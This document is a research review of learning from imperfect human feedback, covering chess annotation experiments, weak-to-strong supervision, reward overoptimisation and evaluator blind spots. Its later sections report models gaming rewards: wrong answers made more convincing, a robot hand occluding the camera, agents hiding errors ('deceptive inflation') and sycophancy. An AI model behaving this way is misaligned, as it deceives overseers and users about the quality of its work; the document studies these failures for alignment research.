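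When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The reversed explanation is almost as short as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are among the shortest, such as one in which the person has no goals and simply behaves as observed. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.

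Kaufmann and colleagues cite this result as a weakness of learning from demonstrations, and say that interactive feedback can use well-chosen questions to separate preferences from irrelevant noise. Such questions can reduce random error, but people's answers are also behaviour, so the same competing explanations apply to them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people want or how they reason that do not come from observation. The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong normative assumption that people are more likely to choose whichever output they value more. Under this assumption, every systematic error in people's choices looks like something they want.

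Logical tasks allow a much better assumption about what evaluators want. A developer who asks for the valid proof can reasonably assume that evaluators are trying to find it, and can treat their failures on proofs of known validity as errors. It is therefore easier to tell errors from goals in logic than in matters of taste. The problem returns when a judgment involves both, as when an evaluator prefers a slower program and nobody knows whether they misjudged its speed or valued its simplicity.

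### Verdicts that depend on what the agent will do next

Whether a move is good can depend on how the player continues. A sacrifice may win if the player finds six precise moves afterwards and lose otherwise. Evaluators who compare parts of a game, a drive or a coding session must therefore assume something about how the agent will continue.

Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model as if people added up the rewards visible in each clip. A later alternative, the *regret model*, assumes that people judge each action by how much worse it is than the best available one, if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues propose that people judge actions by how they expect the particular agent to behave. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland.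 The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If an evaluator prefers it because they expect perfect driving, but training produces a slightly clumsy driver, the car may go over the edge.

They tested the consequences in a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid with two cliff squares and a goal. The agent took a random action some fixed share of the time, and simulated evaluators judged its routes by assuming an error rate that could be right or wrong. The correct assumption usually gave the best results. When half of the agent's actions were random, evaluators who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for those who assumed a flawless agent. The opposite mistake lowered the return more. For a flawless agent, the correct assumption gave 7.9, but assuming that a tenth of its actions were random gave only 3.5. The one exception was an agent that acted randomly a tenth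 of the time, for which assuming flawless play worked better than assuming the true rate.

Dandekar and colleagues also had people compare 15 pairs of driving-simulator videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both legally. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no such video. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than those who had seen good driving ($p=0.015$). The effect was small, and the group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The researchers analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence, and kept 46 people per group out of 259 recruits, so the result may not hold for less careful or less confident evaluators.

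Evaluators can disagree because they expect different things of an agent, and this is easy to mistake for error. Two evaluators may both understand a coding agent's plan to change a live database directly. One approves the plan because they expect the agent to recover if something fails halfway, while the other doesn't expect this and rejects it. Collecting more verdicts would average their expectations, which is useful only if the average expectation is about right. This problem doesn't arise with a finished proof, because its validity doesn't depend on what its author does next.

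Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about an agent's known limitations. Training evaluators can also change how they judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), verdicts from evaluators trained to judge by regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than verdicts from untrained evaluators. Teaching people to add up visible rewards led to comparatively poor results. But judging by regret assumes perfect play, so it suits only an agent that will come close to playing perfectly. Telling evaluators about the agent once is also unlikely to be enough, because its abilities change as it trains. A verdict that was sensible for the weaker agent of the first round may be too cautious for the agent of the tenth, and the reward model learns from both.

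## Evidence from chess: learning from imperfect human judgement

People who check a trained model tend to make the same mistakes as the people who trained it, so it is usually hard to tell whether human verdicts have made the model better at a complex logical task. Chess avoids this problem because game results measure a program's strength regardless of what anyone thinks of its moves. Researchers can train a program on players' opinions about moves and then have it play hundreds of games. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead over an opponent corresponds to an expected score of about 64 percent, and a 300-point lead to about 85 percent.

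### From annotation symbols to an evaluation function

Strong players often publish annotated games, using symbols to grade moves from "!!" (very good) through "!?" (interesting) to "??" (very poor). Other symbols grade positions in seven steps, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and Buro) introduced the idea of tuning a chess program on such annotations. *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2012) applied it to a commercial database with 86,767 annotated games. Most of the annotators were strong professionals, often grandmasters. They had no time limit and could consult colleagues, books and computers, so their verdicts were far more careful than those of a crowdworker who has three minutes to compare each pair.

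The symbols have an order but no fixed values, since nobody knows how many more games a "!" wins than a "!?". Annotators also use them differently. One may call an advantage decisive that another calls moderate. Wirth and Fürnkranz therefore turned the symbols into comparisons. If an annotator gave one move "!?" and an alternative in the same position "??", the first move should lead to a better position than the second. This produced 190,143 usable comparisons.

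They used the comparisons to set the weights in Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess engine. Like most engines of the time, Cuckoo searches through possible continuations and scores the positions at the end of each line with an evaluation function. Its function is a weighted sum of 16 features, such as the difference in material, the placement of each type of piece and the safety of the king:

$$h(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{16}w_k f_k(s).$$

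A comparison that favours position $s$ over position $s'$ then becomes a condition on the weights:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{16}w_k\big(f_k(s)-f_k(s')\big)>0.$$

The fitting algorithm looks for weights that violate these conditions as little as possible. As in the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two scores matters. Before comparing two moves, the researchers had the engine play out any exchange of pieces. Otherwise, a player who had just given up a knight and was about to capture one in return would have appeared to be losing.

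### Agreement with annotators and playing strength

Fewer than 0.2 percent of the comparisons directly contradicted one another. This is limited evidence that random error was rare, because two annotators can contradict each other only if both grade the same two moves in the same position, and after the opening most positions occur in only one game. Annotators who consult the same books and engines may also make the same mistakes, which would not show up as contradictions.

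Wirth and Fürnkranz fitted six versions of the engine to different amounts of data. These versions played a tournament against the original Cuckoo and a version that used new random weights for every position it evaluated.

| Evaluation function | Annotators' comparisons predicted correctly | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 2332 |
| Weights fitted to annotations | 65% | Roughly 2520 to 2640 |
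| Original Cuckoo weights | 66% | 2966 |
| Best non-linear function | 69% | Did not play |

The annotations contained useful information, since the fitted engines beat the random one and tended to improve with more data. But the fitted engines remained more than 300 points behind the original, a gap at which the weaker side scores about 15 percent.

The original and fitted weights predicted the annotators' preferences almost equally well, although one set produced a far stronger player. Developers usually judge a reward model by the same measure, its accuracy on comparisons not used in training. Here that accuracy reflected almost none of the difference in playing strength. One reason may be that it counts every comparison equally. Misjudging a subtle choice between two good moves lowers accuracy as much as preferring a move that gives away a queen, but the second mistake loses far more games.

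### What annotators leave out

Two years later, in *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (2014), Wirth and Fürnkranz added the symbols for positions. They compared only positions from the same game, so that differences between annotators' scales would not matter. This gave 5.05 million comparisons, more than 25 times as many as the move symbols had provided. Engines fitted to the position comparisons played much better than engines fitted to the move comparisons, but the original Cuckoo was still stronger. A shortage of data does not explain this, because using all the games worked hardly any better than using a tenth of them.

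The fitted engines undervalued material. The researchers suspected that annotators mainly mark positions that are interesting or unclear, and rarely note that a player who has lost a queen for nothing is losing. To test this, they took positions that an annotator had called decisive and removed another piece from the losing side, which should make the position hopeless. Adding 3.41 million comparisons with these artificial positions produced the strongest fitted engine, but it was still weaker than the original. Adding positions in which a player had resigned brought no further gain.

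Skipping obvious positions can distort a fit even if every verdict is correct. Suppose White is a knight ahead in 1,000 positions, but Black's attack is strong enough to be winning in 50 of them. An annotator marks all 50 of these surprising positions but only 50 of the other 950. White is better in 95 percent of all the positions but in only half of the annotated ones. A Bradley–Terry fit to the full set would give the extra knight a score of $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.94$, while a fit to the annotated set would give it zero. More annotations chosen the same way would not change the result.

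In RLHF the developer chooses what people judge, so evaluators cannot skip the obvious cases. But the outputs usually come from a policy that already avoids crude errors, so comparing them may provide just as little information about how bad those errors are.

Cuckoo's original weights were used in the same kind of simple evaluation function as the learned ones, so the function's simplicity does not explain the gap in strength. Better weights existed, but the algorithm did not find them from the annotations. A weighted sum may still have failed to capture some of what the annotators knew. For example, it cannot express that an open file is worth more when the enemy king stands on it, unless someone adds a feature for that combination. The non-linear functions predicted the annotations better, but Wirth and Fürnkranz could not easily use them in the engine, so the playing strength of these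 functions is unknown.

Because annotators could use chess engines, the experiment is also weak evidence about unaided human judgement. Annotators probably copied some of their verdicts from an engine, and the fitted engines might have been weaker without those verdicts.

It is also unclear whether stronger annotators would have helped much. In *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010) trained four functions, each on the games of weak players from a different rating group, hoping to create computer opponents of matching strength. They assumed that each player preferred the move played to every other legal move. The resulting programs differed much less than the players did, and some of the differences were spurious. Fitting a simple function to thousands of games may average out many of the players' individual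 mistakes, along with much of what distinguishes a better player from a worse one.

### Learning from the tone of comments

Most chess players who comment on games online write in sentences rather than symbols. *SentiMATE* (Kamlish, Chocron and McCarthy, 2019) tried to learn from the tone of these comments. The researchers started with about 300,000 commented moves, mostly from a chess forum. They trained one language model to find comments about the quality of a move and another to tell praise from criticism, which left about 15,000 moves labelled good or bad. A neural network then learned to predict the label from the board before and after the move.

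The second language model classified 91 percent of its test comments correctly but was less reliable on rare words. It classified "an atrocious display" as positive, though with low confidence. Tone is also an indirect guide to the quality of a move. A sentence about an attack on the queen may sound negative while describing an excellent move for the attacker.

SentiMATE won 81 of 100 games against a program that played at random. Because it had trouble delivering checkmate, the researchers stopped each game after 40 moves and awarded the win to whichever side the engine Stockfish rated as ahead. Stockfish evaluates such positions reliably, but anyone who knows the basics of chess should beat a random player almost every time. SentiMATE also beat a version of DeepChess, a neural-network program, that looked only one move ahead. That comparison consisted of two games, one with each colour,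 because neither program's play involved chance. *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)* (Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro, 2023) describes the 81 percent as covering both opponents, but it applies only to the random one.

Their own project looked for better comments in a textbook by the chess master Edward Lasker. The best model classified the tone of his sentences about moves with an F1 score of 68 percent (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). Lasker often explains a move by describing what would go wrong without it, so it is hard to tell from the tone whether he recommends it.

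### When the result of the game is the reward

A program can learn from the results of games instead of from human judgements. Thrun (1994) built an early example, NeuroChess. In *self-play*, the program generates the games by playing against copies of itself, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The rules of chess determine this reward, so an evaluator's misconceptions cannot affect it.

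Self-play can also teach what annotators leave out. A program that undervalues its queen will lose it and then lose the game, and training will raise the queen's value without an annotator having to explain that queens matter. Real and Blair, in *Learning a Multi-Player Chess Game with TreeStrap*, trained a weighted sum of features by self-play on a chess variant for teams. They got the best results when the program learned the value of the pieces first and the finer points later. Wirth and Fürnkranz recommend combining annotations with self-play.

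The disadvantage is that one result gives very little information about any one move. If a move raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent, a program would need about 5,000 games with that move and 5,000 with the alternative to distinguish them reliably by results alone. A good annotator can convey the same information with a single exclamation mark. Kamlish and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that mastered chess through self-play, needed millions of rounds of training and thousands of specialised chips.

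Few tasks outside games have results as easy to obtain and as hard to dispute as those of chess, though automatic checks provide something similar for some proofs and programs.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, learned the board game Go from human games and then from self-play. In March 2016 it played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the expert commentators. One called it very strange and another thought it was a mistake. According to Google Arts & Culture, one commentator called it an original move while double-checking his screens for an error. Gigaom's *AI Minute* puts the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and Lee said afterwards that it had played a near perfect game.

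If asked to compare move 37 with a conventional move as soon as they saw it, most of the commentators would probably have chosen the conventional one. Even if they had preferred move 37, training might not have made the policy likely to play it. Suppose training starts from a policy that imitates human play and gives the move a probability of 1 in 10,000. Under the solution of the RLHF objective, the move's score must be $\beta\ln 9{,}999\approx 9.2\beta$ higher than that of the alternatives for its probability to reach one half. With $\beta=0.5$, the difference is 4.6, which requires evaluators to prefer the move in 99 percent of comparisons.

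Experts may still be able to judge such moves. Fan Hui, the European champion, had trained with AlphaGo for months and reportedly needed about ten seconds to see how move 37 worked with the stones already on the board. The commentators' doubts were also reasonable, because most moves that look like mistakes are mistakes. People remember this one because AlphaGo won, and knowing that a decision turned out well makes it look wiser. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes another early move, in the fifth game, that looked like an error but might have been a creative idea. AlphaGo won that game too, but the win did not settle whether the move was an error.

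### Strong students of weak teachers

Few people can judge superhuman play, so experiments on how a strong model learns from a weaker judge often use a small model in place of the person. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with language models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. One of their tests used chess puzzles from the website Lichess, in which the model had to find the best move. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers and had it answer another 50,000. A larger model, the student, then trained on the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

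$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{same model trained on correct answers}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

For example, if the supervisor solves 30 percent of the puzzles, the student 50 percent and the model trained on correct answers 80 percent, the student has recovered 40 percent of the gap.

Students almost always beat their supervisors, but on chess the size of the gain depended heavily on the difference in size between the two models. A student could recover more than 40 percent of the gap when its supervisor was only a little smaller, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, the opposite of what happened on language tasks. Training on answers from very weak supervisors even made some students solve fewer puzzles than before.

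Burns and colleagues got better results in chess by supervising in smaller steps. The smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. With this method, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of levelling off. The same approach helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies. On the preference task, which is the closest to RLHF, students trained in the ordinary way usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

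People can often judge easy cases correctly even if they fail on hard ones, so the researchers also trained models only on correct answers to easy puzzles. This improved the models' average score, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

Researchers still only partly understand why a student can outperform its teacher. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, although the training rewarded copying. They suggest that the student already has much of the knowledge it needs and the weak answers only draw it out. The chess models had trained on many games by fairly strong players before they trained on any puzzles. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that teacher and student have learned different things. *From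 Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews theoretical work that attributes them to the student's inability to fit the teacher's mistakes.

That inability need not come from a difference in size. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a teacher and student of exactly the same kind, in which only the limited number of labels prevents the student from copying the teacher perfectly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that developers should avoid training the student for too long, since it will eventually learn the teacher's errors as well.

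Recent chess results are much better than those of 2023. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a teacher model's internal activations whether its answer to a puzzle was correct. They then trained the student model only on the answers the network rated most likely to be correct. The table shows the share of test puzzles solved by the largest students from two language model families, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, all trained on the same number of puzzles.

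| | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6.9% | 28.5% |
| Student, unfiltered answers from the teacher | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Student, filtered answers from the teacher | 44.1% | 41.5% |
| Student, correct answers | 39.9% | 54.5% |

By Burns and colleagues' measure, the Qwen3 student recovered 95 percent of the gap without filtering and more than all of it with filtering. Passing the task through a chain of increasingly large models raised its score to 48.2 percent. The OLMo 2 student had a much better teacher but recovered only 38 percent of the gap without filtering and 50 percent with it. All the models scored zero before training, so part of each student's improvement may have come from learning what kind of answer the test expected.

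Training on Qwen3's filtered answers worked better than training on correct ones, mainly because of which puzzles the filter chose. About 5 percent of the chosen answers differed from the official solution, and correcting them slightly lowered the student's score, from 44.1 to 43.6 percent. Stockfish rated some of these moves stronger than the official ones. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but choosing equally easy puzzles at random, without filtering out wrong answers, did not help the largest student. As with the grandmasters' annotations, the choice of positions affected the result even where the verdicts were accurate.

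The filter itself has to learn from puzzles with known answers. Chess has plenty of these, but a developer who needs human feedback because nobody knows the right answers may have no suitable ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also leave noisy human labels to future work. Large language models may copy people's errors more easily than a small model's, because they train on so much human writing that they become good at predicting what people will say. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic, and suggest checking them by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest available models.

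## What training does with errors left in the reward

A student model that imitates a weak teacher copies some of the teacher's mistakes, but imitation doesn't train it to make them more often than the teacher did. Reinforcement learning can make mistakes much more common. It raises the probability of any output that scores above average, including outputs that do so because an evaluator made a mistake. If those outputs score higher than correct ones, they will replace the correct ones under strong enough training, even if evaluators hardly ever saw such outputs.

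### How the policy responds to scores

In a single situation, the RLHF objective asks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The score $\hat r(y)$ equals $\beta\ln e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}.$$

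Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$ over all outputs. Dividing by $Z$ gives a probability distribution,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

and the objective becomes $\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its odds of giving one output rather than another are the old odds times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. A lead of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.6 when $\beta=1$ and by 148 when $\beta=0.1$.

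Suppose a model answers a hard problem correctly 40 percent of the time, and the reward model scores those answers 1. Another 58 percent of the answers are plainly wrong and score 0. The last 2 percent are wrong but so convincing that they score 1.5. The reward model looks very good because it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one in 97 percent of comparisons. The table shows the best policy for different strengths of the KL penalty.

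| | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 58% | 2% | 0.43 |
| β = 1 | 62% | 33% | 5% | 0.70 |
| β = 0.5 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.90 |
| β = 0.25 | 72% | 2% | 26% | 1.11 |
| β = 0.1 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 1.44 |

The average reward rises steadily down the table, but the share of correct answers peaks at about 77.5 percent, near $\beta=0.37$. As $\beta$ falls, an output gains probability while its score is above the policy's current average. Correct answers gain at first because the policy still gives many plainly wrong ones, which keep the average below 1. Once the average passes 1, correct answers score below it and lose probability. A developer who watches only the reward would miss this decline.

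### Overoptimisation

This turn from improvement to decline is called overoptimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge true quality would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

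They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one that scores highest. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

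Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. That is mildly reassuring about stronger models, although the comparison covered only two policy sizes.

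Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Outputs with proxy score $\hat x$ then have an average gold score of

$$\hat x\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise varies as much as quality does, half of any gain in reward is a gain in quality, so quality rises less than reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that the noise must have a different distribution or that something besides noise was involved. An error specific to one kind of output, like the convincing answers in the table, would produce the pattern they saw.

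These experiments used GPT-3 models on general instructions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation and similar methods. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the problem. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the errors, because the policy learns them directly from the comparisons.

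The other change concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how widely quality varies between outputs, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving the policy further than roughly $\ln(pM)$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. If $p$ is 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 37 percent. In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and curves of this form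 explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

The same law holds when the comparisons contain random errors. But the theory assumes that the verdicts otherwise follow true quality, so it doesn't cover mistakes that evaluators share.

### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty discourages outputs that were rare before training, which helps if the outputs that exploit the reward are among them. If the convincing wrong answers in the example had started at 0.02 percent instead of 2 percent, training at $\beta=0.1$ would have left 93 percent of answers correct. This only delays the problem, however, because the correct share would fall to 8 percent at $\beta=0.05$.

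The penalty also applies to rare outputs whose high scores are correct. It penalizes an insightful proof that the starting policy almost never writes exactly as much as an equally rare fallacy. Similarly, a policy trained on human games would need a very large reward to play AlphaGo's move 37. Setting $\beta$ high enough to prevent unusual mistakes therefore also prevents the policy from learning unusual insights.

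In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping early. It changed how far the policy moved, but not its gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also note that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a worse failure, which depends on how large the rarest errors are. Suppose an output with a starting probability of one in a million gets a score of 1,000 by mistake. A policy that gives this output 1 percent of the time raises its average reward by 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. The other 99 percent of its outputs are the same as before, so it is hardly any better. If still rarer outputs have still larger errors, as happens when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, a policy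 can earn unlimited reward without improving.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when extreme errors are rare enough (a *light-tailed* distribution), loosening the penalty can bring unlimited gains in quality. The proof assumes that errors are independent of quality, but in the worked example they are not, because only wrong answers get the undeserved scores. Kwa and colleagues also measured existing reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails, but caution that future sources of reward could be different.

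Even where some value of $\beta$ works well, a developer has to find it. In the example, the best value is the one at which correct answers are most common, and finding it requires a measure of correctness that does not share the reward's mistakes, such as a set of problems with known answers.

### Approval without improvement

People who share the original evaluators' blind spots may think the trained model has improved when it has not. Wen and colleagues tested this with human evaluators on two tasks with known correct answers.

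In the first task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (units roughly the size of a word), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, another model wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem. Both models had about seven billion parameters. For the questions, the researchers trained with two reward models. One was trained on judgements people made, without a time limit, of arguments about such passages. The other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the replies of two chatbots. For the programs, the reward came from the two simple tests that stood in for human checking.

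The evaluators were 35 experienced English readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes for each question. The Python students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training on 250 problems, without knowing which version they were judging, and nobody saw the same problem twice. They earned more for correct verdicts.

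| | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The false positive rates in the last column cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they rose because the wrong answers changed, not because the model failed different problems. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more often after training than a coin toss would have been.

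The trained models' wrong arguments were more coherent and seemed better supported. Their wrong programs were harder to read and less likely to contain the mistakes people look for first. These changes don't require any intention to mislead, because training replaced wrong answers that looked wrong with wrong answers that looked right.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Between 71 and 90 percent of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. The evaluators weren't trying less hard either. They used the full three minutes for questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540. When the researchers trained on true correctness as a control, instead of the imperfect rewards, correctness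 improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It was nearly perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on the RLHF-trained model it did little better than guessing.

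### How far the experiment reaches

The most serious objection is that the reward for programs came from two simple tests, not human verdicts, so training was almost certain to produce programs that pass simple tests. The result for programs also comes from only ten evaluators and has the weakest statistical support of the three results ($p=0.049$). The objection does not apply to the questions, where both reward models learned from real human judgements and the false positive rate rose even more.

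The time limits were the same before and after training, so they can't explain the increase by themselves. The judgements used for the first reward model had no time limit, and training on them still made wrong answers more convincing. But three minutes is a short time to check an argument about a long passage. People with an hour would surely have caught more errors, and a much longer check might have closed the gap between the two versions.

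The models were small by the standards of 2026, and it is unclear which way size would change the result. A model that cannot solve a problem produces no correct answers for training to reinforce, so the reward can only shift probability from one wrong answer to another. A stronger model would solve more problems, which would give training more correct answers to reinforce, but its remaining mistakes would probably be harder to see.

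Some later evidence comes from experiments that replace the human evaluator with an AI judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, describes one in which researchers trained policies against judges that reason before deciding. The policies' outputs also fooled the separate judge that was supposed to measure true quality, and won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing test. As in the experiment with people, the outputs did well with a judge that had played no part in training. But creative writing has no correct answers, and a mistake that fools two AI judges may not fool a person.

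### What evaluators cannot see

Evaluators who see only part of what happened can reward the wrong behaviour without any mistake in reasoning. OpenAI described an example in a 2017 post about the work of Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged it through a single camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

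Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a theory. They assume that an evaluator sees some evidence, forms a belief about what happened and judges the policy by its expected value under that belief. The value the evaluator perceives is then

$$\text{perceived value}=\text{true value}+E^+-E^-,$$

where $E^+$ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the policy's results and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Compare the policy with the highest perceived value to the one with the highest true value. If the first is truly worse but looks at least as good, $E^+-E^-$ must be larger for it. It must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

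When evaluators overestimate an agent's performance more, the result is what Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. Suppose one coding agent shows its error messages, so the evaluator can see exactly when it fails. It installs software successfully 80 percent of the time. Another agent hides the messages and succeeds only 70 percent of the time, because it cannot use them to correct itself, but an evaluator who sees no errors assumes it succeeds 90 percent of the time. RLHF will favour the second agent. When evaluators underestimate performance less, the result is *overjustification*, in which an agent sacrifices real performance to prove that it did its job, for example by spending half of its time on a detailed log.

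If a developer knows what the evaluators saw and how they formed their beliefs, the comparisons may contain enough information to recover the true values. Lang and colleagues show that this is possible in some cases, but that in others several goals fit the same verdicts and no amount of data can separate them. The problem is more pressing for a coding agent that works for hours than for a finished proof, because an evaluator can read every line of the proof but will probably judge the agent by its final report.

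### Sycophancy

A policy can also learn *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they already believe or would like to hear. RLHF can reinforce it because evaluators tend to accept arguments for conclusions they agree with. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

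The same tendency appears in mathematics. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered competition problems so that the statement to be proved was false, then asked models for a proof. The best model tested, GPT-5, accepted the false statement 29 percent of the time. This does not show that human feedback caused the errors, since a model may fail to detect that a statement is false.

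### Learning from randomly flipped rewards

Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate many errors in the reward. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also trained it with the reward reversed on a random share of the problems, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 75.85 percent with accurate rewards and 72.02 percent with 40 percent of the problems reversed. Training failed when half the problems were reversed.

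The solution of the KL-penalised objective shows why training can tolerate 40 percent random errors. If all wrong answers in the earlier example score 0 instead, and 40 percent of the rewards are flipped at random, a correct answer scores 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.2, but correct answers still score higher. At $\beta=0.1$ the best policy is correct 83 percent of the time, and at $\beta=0.05$ it is correct 97 percent of the time. By contrast, the reward that overrated only 2 percent of the outputs left 12 percent correct at $\beta=0.1$, and reducing $\beta$ lowered that share further.

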